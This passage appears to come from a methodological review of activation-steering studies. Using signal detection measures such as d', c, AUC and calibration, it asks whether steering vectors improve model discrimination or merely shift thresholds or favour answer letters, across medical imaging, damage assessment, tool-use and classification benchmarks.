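On this test set, answering "Yes" to everything gives an F1 of 780/1,014, or 0.769. MedGemma's F1 without steering was 0.576, so a vector that made it call every X-ray pneumonia would have raised its score by 0.19. The text vector raised F1 to 0.868, the image vector to 0.859, and the yes/no vector, which has no disease content, to 0.873, the highest of the three.

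The researchers then calibrated the threshold for each condition by finding the one with the highest F1 on 100 separate X-rays, and applied it to the test set. If steering only adds b to every margin, the best threshold also rises by b, and the answers don't change. Rescaling the margins cancels in the same way. So neither a shift nor a rescaling can explain a gain that remains after calibration.

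| Model | Vector | Calibrated F1, unsteered | Calibrated F1, steered | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | Text | 0.891 | 0.885 | −0.018 to 0.036 |
| MedGemma | Image | 0.891 | 0.899 | −0.026 to 0.039 |
| MedGemma | Yes/no | 0.891 | 0.887 | −0.051 to 0.032 |
| CheXOne | Text | 0.853 | 0.867 | −0.046 to 0.063 |
| CheXOne | Image | 0.853 | 0.852 | −0.052 to 0.040 |
| CheXOne | Yes/no | 0.853 | 0.807 | −0.067 to 0.003 |
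| NV-Reason | Text | 0.769 | 0.862 | 0.039 to 0.119 |
| NV-Reason | Image | 0.769 | 0.873 | 0.063 to 0.124 |
| NV-Reason | Yes/no | 0.769 | 0.798 | 0.018 to 0.091 |

Moving MedGemma's threshold without any steering raised its F1 from 0.576 to 0.891, which is higher than the F1 with any of the vectors at the original threshold. Adding a vector after moving the threshold made no clear difference.

The way Farina and colleagues chose their vectors probably inflated the uncalibrated gains. For each vector, they tried 45 combinations of layer and strength and kept the one with the highest F1, before calibrating any threshold. This kind of search favours the combination that best corrects the model's bias.

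Compared with 20 random vectors of the same length, MedGemma's text vector also produced a larger increase in uncalibrated F1. The vector was clearly not an arbitrary disturbance, but it brought no improvement once the threshold was set correctly.

### The gain that survived calibration

Even after calibration, NV-Reason's F1 rose by about 0.09 with the text vector and 0.10 with the image vector. Neither a pure offset nor a rise in the probability of both answers can explain this. NV-Reason originally gave "Yes" and "No" very little probability, and the image vector raised their combined probability to 25%, but the score depends only on the margin between them.

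The one technical exception comes from rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, any margin above about 17 becomes a probability of exactly 1, so X-rays with different margins can get the same score. An offset could then help by moving the margins back into a range where the scores differ. Farina and colleagues recorded duplicate scores, which would reveal this problem, but do not report how many there were.

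Otherwise, steering either improved how the model ranked the X-rays or made the threshold chosen on the 100 calibration images work better on the test images. The second possibility deserves attention because the unsteered model's calibrated F1, 0.769, is exactly what a model gets by answering "Yes" to everything, so with its threshold it probably answered "Yes" to nearly every test image.

The steered results also suggest that the threshold mattered. PR-AUC is the area under a plot of precision (the share of "Yes" answers that are right) against the hit rate. Like the AUC, it depends only on how the model orders the items.

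| Vector in NV-Reason | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | PR-AUC | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.936 | 0.393 | 0.916 | 0.862 |
| Image | 0.967 | 0.415 | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Yes/no | 0.995 | 0.833 | 0.886 | 0.798 |

The yes/no vector has a higher PR-AUC than the image vector but a much lower F1, because its threshold gave false alarms on 83% of the healthy X-rays. A better threshold might have removed most of the F1 difference. Without the unsteered model's AUC, we can't tell whether steering improved how the model ranked the X-rays at all.

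Farina and colleagues attribute the gain partly to better separation and partly to getting the model to answer in the expected format. They note that a different prompt might have raised the baseline and made steering look less useful.

Calibration is therefore a good test for ruling out an offset, but a weaker test for establishing a gain in sensitivity. It needs labelled examples, and a threshold chosen from only 100 can be wrong. The intervals in the first table account for some of this error, because the researchers resampled the calibration images and chose the threshold again each time. But resampling can't correct for a systematic difference between the calibration images and the test images.

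### Fear and earthquake damage

Zhou's earthquake-damage model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, recognised only 27% of the unsafe buildings. It first wrote a structured description of the damage in the photographs, then used that description, similar past cases and inspection rules to label each building Green, Yellow or Red (unsafe).

Fear makes people judge risks to be higher, so Zhou tried steering the model with a fear vector. This was the model's mean activation on frightening scenes minus its mean activation on neutral ones, with 211 images of each kind. A filter for disasters and damaged buildings removed 45% of the frightening images, so the vector was unlikely to be detecting rubble. Zhou also set the steering strength using the emotion images before testing it on buildings.

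The fear vector raised the share of unsafe buildings labelled Red to 75.7%. Subtracting it eliminated Red labels. A happiness vector built the same way and used at the same relative strength produced only one more correct Red label.

The vector acted mainly by changing the model's damage description, not by promoting the word "Red" at the end. Steering only while the model wrote the description produced 94% of the effect. Steering only the final decision, with the description held fixed, added one correct Red label. How the descriptions changed is less clear, since they reported more severe damage on average whether Zhou added or subtracted the vector.

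The table shows how the labels changed. The counts for the lowered threshold follow from Zhou's reported d' and c. All rates use the log-linear correction.

| Condition | Hits, of 37 | False alarms, of 28 | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear vector added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear vector subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random vector of the same length | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
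| Unsteered, with a lower threshold for Red | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

Adding the fear vector lowered the criterion, c, by 1.515 and discrimination, d', by 0.493. The large drop in c fits the counts, since the model gained 18 hits but also 10 false alarms. Zhou concludes that steering changed the threshold and did not improve discrimination.

### How far to trust the fall in d'

A single false alarm would have lowered the unsteered model's d' to 1.03, the same as with steering, so the apparent loss of sensitivity would have disappeared.

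With no false alarms among 28 buildings, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. At a hit rate of 27%, a false-alarm rate of 10% would give a d' of 0.67, while a rate of 0.1% would give 2.48. The steered value of 1.03 is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.33.

d' is just as fragile under the random vector, which added two hits and two false alarms and lowered d' by 0.60, more than the fear vector did. When the fear vector was subtracted, the model never labeled a building Red, so its answers give no information about its sensitivity to unsafe buildings. The resulting d' of −0.11 comes entirely from applying the correction to groups of unequal size, so the apparent drop of 1.63 doesn't show the substantial loss of discrimination that Zhou takes it to be.

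Zhou also made a more informative comparison by lowering the unsteered model's threshold until it labelled 38 buildings Red, as many as the steered model did. At that threshold, the unsteered model had a d' of 0.53 and the steered model had 1.03, so by this comparison steering raised d' by 0.50.

Whether steering raises or lowers d' therefore depends on which threshold the unsteered model uses. The unsteered model's d' fell by 0.99 when only the threshold moved, so either the two groups have different spreads or the estimates are very noisy. Steering gave three more hits and three fewer false alarms than adjusting the threshold, too few to establish the practical advantage that Zhou sees in its higher d'. The study shows that the threshold moved, but not whether sensitivity rose, fell or stayed the same.

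### A scale for the decision to act

Dong and colleagues avoided some of these problems with a larger test, FLIPACT, in which a rule determines how much evidence there is for acting. Each of its 1,880 main questions describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise.

The rule gives the situation a number v, where 0 is normal. A body that is slightly cold is at −1, and one that is very hot is at +2. Each tool moves v by a set amount, so an ice bath moves it by −2. The evidence for using the tool is how much closer it brings the situation to normal:

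evidence = |v| − |v after using the tool|

For a very hot person, the ice bath moves v from 2 to 0, so the evidence is +2 and the right answer is "Yes". For a slightly cold person, the ice bath moves v from −1 to −3, so the evidence is −2. For a slightly hot person, the ice bath moves v from 1 to −1, which is no improvement, so the evidence is 0 and the right answer is "No". The properties of the tools came from language models, but the rule computed every right answer.

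The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's answers. If the curve's crossing point τ is positive, the model is conservative, meaning that it needs more evidence than the rule requires. Eighteen of the 21 models with a reliable τ were conservative.

The curve is a simplification. Across those 21 models, the median share of "Yes" answers was 13% at an evidence score of −1, 40% at 0, 43% at +1 and 46% at +3. The answers depended mostly on whether a tool pushed in the right direction and little on how much it helped. In nine models the share never reached 50%, so their τ is a point on the fitted curve that the data never reach. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the sign of τ and the ranking of models it gives.

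### Caution or a preference for "No"

A positive τ can also come from a preference for the word "No", so the researchers asked 16 models the reversed questions, where "No" favours acting. The cautious models changed their answers to match. Five of them, including Phi-4 and three Gemma models, said "Yes" to 19 to 36% of the questions about whether an action was wise and to 75 to 90% of the reversed questions. GLM-4-32B and three Qwen3.5 models mostly said "No" to both versions, so their answers to the reversed questions favoured nearly every action.

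The table splits τ into its two parts for one model of each kind, with every answer converted into "act" or "don't act".

| Model | τ, original wording | τ, reversed wordings | Threshold on the evidence | Preference for "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1.45 | 2.93 | 2.19 | −0.74 |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | 3.42 |

GLM-4-32B is slightly too ready to act, but its strong preference for "No" makes it look more cautious than Phi-4 on the original wording alone. Its value on the reversed wording is well outside the evidence's range of −3 to 3, so only the sign of that value is informative.

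### Steering the decision to call a tool

To build a steering vector, Dong and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a model's own "Yes" and "No" answers from its activations, without using labels for which answers were correct. They then steered five models on 600 examples from When2Call, a benchmark where the model chooses whether to call a tool, ask for more information, decline or answer directly.

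| Model | Share of examples where it called the tool | c | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% to 60% | −0.18 to −0.32 | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% to 50% | 0.10 to 0.01 | +0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 24% to 29% | 0.78 to 0.59 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 37% to 55% | 0.39 to −0.13 | −3.2 |
| Phi-4 | 57% to 59% | −0.30 to −0.33 | −3.8 |

All five models called the tool more often, but none became much more accurate. For Phi-4, the shift did not hold up when the researchers chose the steering strength on half the examples and tested it on the other half. For Qwen3.5-27B, the shift was no larger than the one random vectors produced.

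This experiment can't show that steering doesn't change sensitivity, because the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value. Some combinations of model and benchmark had no such strength. Their next experiment provides better evidence.

### Training a model to imitate its steered self

The researchers used each steered model as a teacher. The student was the same model without steering, plus a small set of trainable weights. On 940 FLIPACT questions, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the first token of the answer. Those probabilities contained no information about which answers were right beyond what the model already had.

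For comparison, they trained other copies on the correct answers. The table gives results on FLIPACT questions that neither kind of student had seen. Each cell shows three values, measured before training, after imitating the steered model, and after training on correct answers.

| Model | Sensitivity, a | Crossing point, τ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 / 0.55 / 1.09 | 2.33 / −2.11 / −0.02 | 60% / 64% / 78% |
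| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 / 0.73 / 1.22 | 1.88 / 0.86 / 0.18 | 65% / 70% / 83% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 0.36 / 0.35 / 1.56 | 2.17 / 0.30 / −0.41 | 59% / 61% / 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 / 0.42 / 1.16 | 3.47 / 0.19 / 0.08 | 59% / 62% / 79% |

Imitating the steered model changed τ a lot but did not significantly change *a*. Training on the correct answers changed both, and accuracy rose by about 17 to 24 points, compared with one to five for imitation.

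Each pair of questions in FLIPACT concerns the same tool. In Qwen3-8B, imitation raised the margins of both questions in all 354 pairs from the unseen half. The question where acting was right had the higher margin in 69% of pairs before training and 68 to 69% afterwards. Among questions the original model had answered "No", the trained model consistently switched to "Yes" on 220 of 286 where the tool would help, but also on 137 of 311 where it would do harm.

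The nearly constant AUC is stronger evidence that sensitivity stayed the same, because Dong and colleagues measured AUC on five other benchmarks that they had not used to choose the steering strength.

d' would have been misleading on QuestBench, one of these tests, where the model must judge whether a problem contains enough information to solve it. Qwen3-8B's d' rose by 0.72 while its AUC fell by 0.012. The z-ROC had a slope of 1.42 instead of 1, and c moved by about 2. Moving that far along a line with that slope should raise d' by about 0.69, which accounts for almost the whole increase.

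Training on the correct answers improved sensitivity (d') only on FLIPACT. On other benchmarks, d' rose for some students and fell for others, and training on shuffled answers produced changes of similar size. The students had become better at this kind of physical question, but not generally better at deciding when to act.

### How much of the shift was a preference for "Yes"?

At least on FLIPACT, most of the change came from a preference for "Yes". After imitating its steered self, Qwen3-8B recommended acting 30 percentage points more often under the original wording, but 11 points less often under the reversed wordings. Greater readiness to act would have raised both figures, while a preference for "Yes" would have raised the first and lowered the second. The same split as before attributes about 20 points to the preference and 9 to readiness to act. In Gemma-3-12b, the whole change came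 from the preference.

The shift was also much larger on benchmarks whose answers are "Yes" and "No". In Qwen3-8B, c fell by 1.97 on QuestBench but by only 0.05 on When2Call, where the answers are letters.

Still, a preference for "Yes" did not explain everything. The researchers trained another student to imitate a teacher whose "Yes" logit they had raised by a constant. This student's criterion moved less than that of the student with the steered teacher, both on When2Call and on a benchmark where the model writes its reply freely. In Qwen3-8B it moved about half as far on When2Call and three quarters as far on the other benchmark. In Gemma-3-12b it didn't move towards acting on either. Steering had therefore changed more than the preference for "Yes", but the extra shifts in the criterion c were small, between 0.025 and 0.074.

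For practical purposes, adding a constant to the log-odds of one answer worked just as well as steering. Dong and colleagues used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose either the constant or the direction and strength of steering. The table counts pairs of a model and a benchmark, with five models and up to five benchmarks. The constant applies to only 20 of the 25 pairs because one benchmark has no fixed answer token.

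| Method | Improved | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always steer towards acting | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| Steer by an amount chosen for each benchmark | 5 | 19 | 1 |
| Add a constant to one answer | 5 | 15 | 0 |

The constant matched or beat the chosen steering on 19 of the 20 combinations, as we would expect if the useful part of steering is an answer offset. When a model writes its answer freely, there is no single token to adjust, but steering is still an option.

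### When a moved threshold raises accuracy

With equal spreads, signal detection theory gives balanced accuracy as a function of d' and c:

balanced accuracy = ½ [Φ(d'/2 − c) + Φ(d'/2 + c)]

Here Φ, the inverse of z, gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. For a given d', balanced accuracy is highest when c is 0 and falls by the same amount whether c is positive or negative. If d' is 1, balanced accuracy is 69% at a c of 0, 67% at 0.5 or −0.5, and 62% at 1 or −1. Moving the threshold therefore raises balanced accuracy if it brings c closer to 0 and lowers it if it moves c further away.

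Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found both outcomes with a single method, visual contrastive decoding, which is meant to stop models from reporting objects that are not in an image. It compares the model's output for the real image with its output for a distorted one, and suppresses answers that are likely given the distorted one. The model mostly answers "No" on distorted images, so the method pushes its answers towards "Yes".

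"Yes" is the right answer to half the questions in these tests, so the accuracy and the share of "Yes" answers are enough to calculate d' and c.

| Questions | Method | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random objects | Ordinary | 39.2% | 87.1% | 2.75 | 0.66 |
| COCO, random objects | Contrastive | 46.4% | 88.6% | 2.46 | 0.19 |
| GQA, misleading objects | Ordinary | 54.0% | 80.9% | 1.77 | −0.15 |
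| GQA, misleading objects | Contrastive | 63.3% | 78.0% | 1.74 | −0.49 |

On the first set, the model said "Yes" too rarely, and pushing it towards "Yes" raised accuracy even though d' fell. On the second set, it said "Yes" too often, and the same push lowered accuracy. Yin and colleagues got gains similar to those of contrastive decoding by adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, or by changing the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were close.

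They also found that some reported gains came from how the model chose its answers. Suppose "No" is correct, and the model gives it a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Sampling will produce the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. Contrastive decoding includes a rule that removes improbable tokens, which here removes "Yes", so the model always answers "No". The score improves because there is less randomness, without any change in how the model processes the image.

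The formula also predicts most of Dong and colleagues' results with students that imitated steered models. Balanced accuracy rose in all ten tests with a conservative start and fell in 12 of the 13 others, although some of the falls were too small to distinguish from zero.

The exceptions occur when the formula's assumptions don't hold. On QuestBench, Qwen3-8B's c moved further from zero, from 0.71 to about −1.3, yet balanced accuracy rose by four points. The spreads are unequal, so the best threshold is not at zero. On When2Call, steering moved Mistral-Small-24B's c closer to zero but lowered its accuracy. In a repeat of the test with a strength chosen from 50 examples, accuracy fell again and d' fell by 17%, so steering had made the model worse at telling the two kinds of case apart as well as moving its threshold.

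The c that maximizes ordinary accuracy is ln((1 − p) / p) / d', where p is the share of cases where "Yes" is right. In the chest X-ray test, p was 0.625, so with a d' of 2 the best c is −0.26. If only one patient in 20 had pneumonia, the best c would be 1.47, and a vector that moved c to −0.26 would give an accuracy of about 78% instead of 96%. The same vector can therefore help on a benchmark but do harm in a clinic, without changing how well the model distinguishes X-rays that show pneumonia from those that don't.

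### Has steering ever raised sensitivity?

Sensitivity can change without training. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested prompts meant to make models more sceptical of misinformation and measured both AUC and c. Most prompts mainly affected c. In Llama-3.1-8B, several raised c by about 0.3 and changed the AUC by less than 0.005. But in GPT-OSS-20B, a prompt that encouraged scepticism without giving examples raised the AUC by 0.094 from a baseline of 0.726. In Gemma-2-27B, fact-checked examples raised the AUC by 0.072, while examples from an automated pipeline lowered it by the same amount.

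Steering vectors can also make a separate detector more accurate. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) used a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones to train a vector that pushes the activations for true and false statements further apart. A detector that read those activations became more accurate, but this does not show that the model's own answers did.

*CAST* (2026) reports the clearest apparent gain in a model's own answers. It steers the attention of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model, to the image instead of adding a vector for "Yes" or "No". The task was again to say whether an object was in an image. Each row covers 3,000 questions.

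| Questions | Steering | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular objects | None | 0.907 | 0.183 | 2.23 | −0.21 |
| Popular objects | CAST | 0.851 | 0.080 | 2.45 | 0.18 |
| Random objects | None | 0.893 | 0.131 | 2.36 | −0.06 |
| Random objects | CAST | 0.860 | 0.055 | 2.68 | 0.26 |

Accuracy rose by about two points on both sets, and d' rose by 0.22 and 0.31. With this many questions, those increases are unlikely to be due to chance. But c rose too, and if the spreads are unequal, moving the threshold alone can raise d'.

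Yin and colleagues' results for the same model allow a rough check. If contrastive decoding only moves the threshold, the COCO figures imply a z-ROC slope of 0.52. With that slope, d_a, the version of d' for unequal spreads, falls from 2.25 to 2.22 on popular objects and rises from 2.29 to 2.40 on random ones. The gain on popular objects disappears, and about a third of the gain on random objects remains. The GQA figures imply a slope of 0.91, which would preserve most of the gain on both. The result is promising but uncertain, and ROC curves built from the model's margins, with and without CAST, would settle it.

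## Does a steering vector act on the meaning of an answer or on the answer token?

Suppose a model classifies behaviours as A (taboo), B (normal) or C (expected). A researcher adds a steering vector that points from taboo to expected behaviours, and the model now answers "C" more often. The vector may push the model towards the meaning "expected" or just towards the letter "C", and the researcher can't tell which if the letters keep the same meanings in every test. Reassigning the letters can separate the two effects, much as Dong and colleagues used reversed wordings to separate caution from a preference for "No".

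### Why d' under one answer key cannot settle it

In a hypothetical test with only taboo and expected behaviours, the margin of "expected" over "taboo" averages +1 for expected behaviours and −1 for taboo ones, with a standard deviation of 1, whichever letters stand for the two answers. A steering vector then shifts the margin by 2, either towards "expected" or towards the letter "C".

| Answer key | Vector favours | Margin, expected behaviours | Margin, taboo behaviours | d' | c |
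|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C means expected | "expected" | +3 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| C means expected | the letter C | +3 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| C means taboo | "expected" | +3 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| C means taboo | the letter C | −1 | −3 | 2 | +2 |

Under the original key, the two vectors give the same margin on every item, so no statistic calculated from those margins can distinguish them. After the swap, d' is still 2 for both vectors, and only the direction of the change in the criterion distinguishes them.

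A rise in d' under one key would not show whether the vector acts on the answer's meaning or on its token either. The vector might have strengthened a link between signs of an expected behaviour and the letter C, and that link might no longer produce correct answers when C means "taboo".

Pooling the two keys before calculating d' creates a different problem. A preference for C adds 2 to half the margins and subtracts 2 from the other half, which raises the standard deviation within each group from 1 to 2.24. The pooled d' falls to 0.89, even though the model separates the behaviours under each key as well as it did without the preference.

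### Early evidence of a letter bias

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets of two-option questions. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven strengths, measured the model's preference for the intended option over the other, and fitted a line to this preference against steering strength. They called the line's slope "steerability". In several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, which means the vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

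In many of these datasets, the slope depended on whether the wanted option was A or B, or "Yes" or "No". This dependence remained even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these options in the data used to build the vectors. The favoured letter differed between datasets, but "Yes" was generally easier to promote than "No".

A letter bias could reverse a steering vector's effect on half the questions. Suppose a vector raises the margin of the wanted option by 3 when that option is A but lowers it by 1 when it is B. Half the sum of the two changes (+3 and −1) is 1, the part that follows the content, and half their difference is 2, the part that favours A. The average effect is positive, even though the vector lowers the margin on every question where the wanted option is B.

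Tan and colleagues point out that correcting the model's ordinary preference for A does not help, because the correction changes the starting margin but not the response to steering. Letter and word biases explained much of the variation in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

Researchers later looked for ways to predict whether a vector would be reliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but each often had the opposite effect on individual questions. Steering worked better when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions and when the two sets of activations were well separated. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the separation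 and steering success across 50 behaviours.

Even a reliable predictor would not show whether the vector acts on meaning or on the answer token. If every positive prompt ended in C and every negative one in A, the letters alone would make the differences very consistent. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) relates the effect to how strongly the unembedding connects the vector to the target token, so its prediction is also about tokens.

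### Changing the answer key while keeping the vector fixed

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (August 2026), Gao, Peng and colleagues tested the two explanations. They built vectors using one answer key, then applied them unchanged to new questions with a different key.

The main dataset, NormBank, labels the same behaviour differently in different contexts. Cooking food on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. Gao and colleagues built three vectors for each of four models, pointing from taboo to normal, from taboo to expected, and from normal to expected. They always used A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected.

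The activations were recorded just after the word "Answer:", before any letter appeared. The vector can still encode a letter, because at that point the model has already read the answer key and is about to choose one.

For each new key, the researchers measured two changes in the margin. The meaning effect is the change in favour of the option that now has the target meaning. The letter effect is the change in favour of the letter that originally had that meaning. They averaged both effects over models and vectors, and subtracted the effects of random vectors of the same length.

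| A, B and C now mean | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

The letter effect stayed large under every key, while the meaning effect almost vanished under one and reversed under two.

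Averaging each column gives a rough estimate of how much of the original effect followed the letter. Each meaning appears with each letter equally often across the six keys, so a fixed preference for certain letters adds nothing to the average meaning effect, nor does a fixed preference for certain meanings add to the average letter effect. The averages are 3.60 for the letter and 1.02 for the meaning. Their sum is 4.61, almost exactly the original 4.63, as expected if the two effects are additive. Roughly four fifths of the apparent success therefore came from the letters.

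Gao and colleagues also measured whether the vectors helped the models rank contexts. For each matched pair, they checked whether the context with the higher label, such as the chef, had the higher margin, which is close to measuring the AUC. Under the original key, steering lowered the share of correctly ordered pairs by 1.5 percentage points compared with random vectors. The vectors had produced a large offset without improving discrimination, but this alone doesn't show whether the offset favoured a letter or a meaning.

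### Letters, rows and other symbols

In those tests, A was always on the first row of the answer key and C on the last, so an apparent preference for C could have been a preference for the last row. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the six assignments of meanings with six row orders and three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), making 108 conditions. They treated A, X and 1 as the same symbol position, as they did B, Y and 2, and C, Z and 3. They kept only the combinations of assignment and symbols that a model could explain correctly when asked about the answer key.

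| Model | Meaning effect | Symbol effect | Row effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The symbol mattered most in three models, but the meaning mattered more in Qwen. The pattern was similar for pairs that the unsteered models classified correctly under all six A/B/C keys, so confusion about the new keys does not explain it.

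The vectors mostly favoured the actual letters rather than an abstract "third option". In Mistral, the symbol effect fell from 4.68 with the labels A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3.

### The part of the vector that moves the letters

Gao and colleagues next looked for the part of the vector responsible. For many training prompts, they calculated which small changes in the activation would most change the differences between the logits of A, B and C. Just 4 to 16 directions, depending on the model, captured most of this sensitivity. They then split each steering vector into a component along those directions and a remainder at right angles to them.

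| Part of the vector | Share of squared length | Share of the letter effect |
|---|---|---|
| Letter-sensitive component | 15.4% | 96.3% |
| Remainder | 84.6% | 1.0% |

The two parts are at right angles, so their shares of the squared length add up to 100%. Most of the vector had almost no influence on the letters, but this part did not have a strong meaning effect either. With the letter-sensitive part removed, the meaning effect was a difference in probability of 0.006, compared with 0.018 for the whole vector on the same tests.

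A direction built only from the sensitivity of the letter logits, and scaled to the steering vector's length, had about twice that vector's letter effect. A vector can therefore produce a letter effect without being built from examples of taboo or expected behaviour.

The letter bias also depended on where the researchers built and added the vector. Halfway through the models, the meaning effect was slightly larger than the letter effect on average, but by three quarters of the way through, the letter effect was larger in all four models. A vector taken from the end of the scenario, before the answer key, had almost no letter effect, but its meaning effect was also close to zero, so avoiding the answer key did not produce a useful vector.

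Averaging vectors built under all six keys worked better. The averaged vector acted more on meaning than on symbols in three models, and in Mistral it still acted more on symbols, but only slightly. Its effect under the original key was 1.26, compared with 4.62 for the original vector, but its effect was larger than the original vector's when the models answered in words. It still did not improve the ranking of matched contexts.

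### When the meaning wins

The letter bias was not universal. On Social Chemistry 101, where models judge actions as bad, OK or good, the meaning effect was larger than the letter effect under all five new keys. The meaning effect ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 in probability, and the letter effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.10.

The task may not be the only reason for the reversal. The paired examples described different actions instead of one action in two contexts, and Gao and colleagues steered three of the four models at earlier layers than on NormBank. Vectors at earlier layers followed meaning more on NormBank too, so the choice of layer could explain part of the reversal.

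On MNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, the letter effect was larger on average than the meaning effect under every new key, but in Qwen the meaning effect was again larger. A different steering method, which changes selected attention heads, produced the letter bias on NormBank in all three models where it worked.

Panickssery and colleagues' published vectors for hallucination and refusal passed a simpler version of the test, in which Gao and colleagues swapped the answer labels A and B. After the swap, the vectors had 94 to 110% of their original effect.

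### A label bias that resembles better reasoning

The same confusion can arise when the answers are words. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) studied a small Llama model that labelled every inference "entailment", meaning that the conclusion follows. That was correct for "Alice is a friend of Bob, so Bob is a friend of Alice", but the correct label for "Alice is married to Bob, so Alice is married to Alice" was "contradiction".

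When the researchers steered the model only on the types of question it had failed, its accuracy on them rose to 100%. They also applied the vector to 500 questions of the types the model already handled well. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now labelled 298 valid inferences as contradictions.

Two other results suggest that the vector acts on the output label. Adding 3 to the logit of "contradiction" gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning tests. Adding the vector only at the final label restored full accuracy on the failed questions, while adding it only during the model's written reasoning did not help.

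The effect of steering strength is less clear. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength corrected the contradictions without damaging the valid inferences, but their table for unrestricted steering lists 100% accuracy on the whole benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and a collapse only at 1.5. An answer offset could also produce that pattern if the margins of the two kinds of question do not overlap, by correcting the bias at lower strengths and overshooting at higher ones. A vector that only adds an offset could then pass this test at one strength and fail it at another.

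### Remapped labels and vectors of equal length

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested function vectors, which are built from the average outputs of attention heads that help a model perform a task. In the main tests, Qwen2.5-7B converted verbs from present to past tense and Llama-3.1-8B translated English into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples with shuffled answers, and the vector was meant to restore the correct task.

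In one test, the researchers assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then reversed the assignment. They split the steering effect as in the A-and-B example above. Half the difference between the two cases is the part of the effect that follows the correct answer, and half the sum is the part that favours one label regardless of its meaning.

| Model | Part that follows the correct answer | Part that favours one label |
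|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.32 | −1.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.25 | +0.23 |

Both values in the first column are negative, whereas a vector that promoted the correct answer would have a positive value there. In Qwen, steering favoured the second label under both assignments, by 1.41 when that label was wrong and by 0.78 when it was right. These results rule out a general "correct answer" signal, but not a vector that promotes Spanish words or past-tense verbs, because the labels were neither.

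The next test compared the steering vectors with other vectors of equal length. An effect of 1 equals the gain in margin from replacing the activation at the answer position, at every remaining layer, with the one from the correct prompt.

| Vector added | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own function vector | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Difference between correct and shuffled prompts | 0.61 | −0.10 |
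| Average of that difference on other prompts | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Function vector for a different task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector had a clear positive effect. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well, so the past-tense vector's success on its own task is poor evidence that it represented the past tense. Shih and colleagues studied one task and one layer in each model, so the two models may not differ this way in general.

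The vectors were also 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between activations on correct and shuffled prompts. When the researchers shrank them to the length of that difference, their effects fell to 0.01 and 0.02. Copying the activation from the correct prompt at a single layer also had almost no effect.

Shih and colleagues contrast this with an edit that did change the state a model used in its computation. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. They then edited part of the model's internal representation of one state without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed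 to match. A fixed push towards one token could not explain this, because the same edit produced different tokens after different moves.

### A third possibility

A vector might instead amplify whichever answer the model already prefers, as Yu and colleagues propose. They tested this in Gemma-3-4B with a fixed vector pointing from wrong answers to correct ones, on questions about social bias and safety. Whichever answer started out more probable gained more from steering, even when that answer was wrong.

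The questions used to build the vector also mattered. In a two-dimensional projection, vectors built from questions where the model preferred the correct answer pointed in nearly the opposite direction to vectors built from questions where it preferred the wrong one, even though both sets were built by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones.

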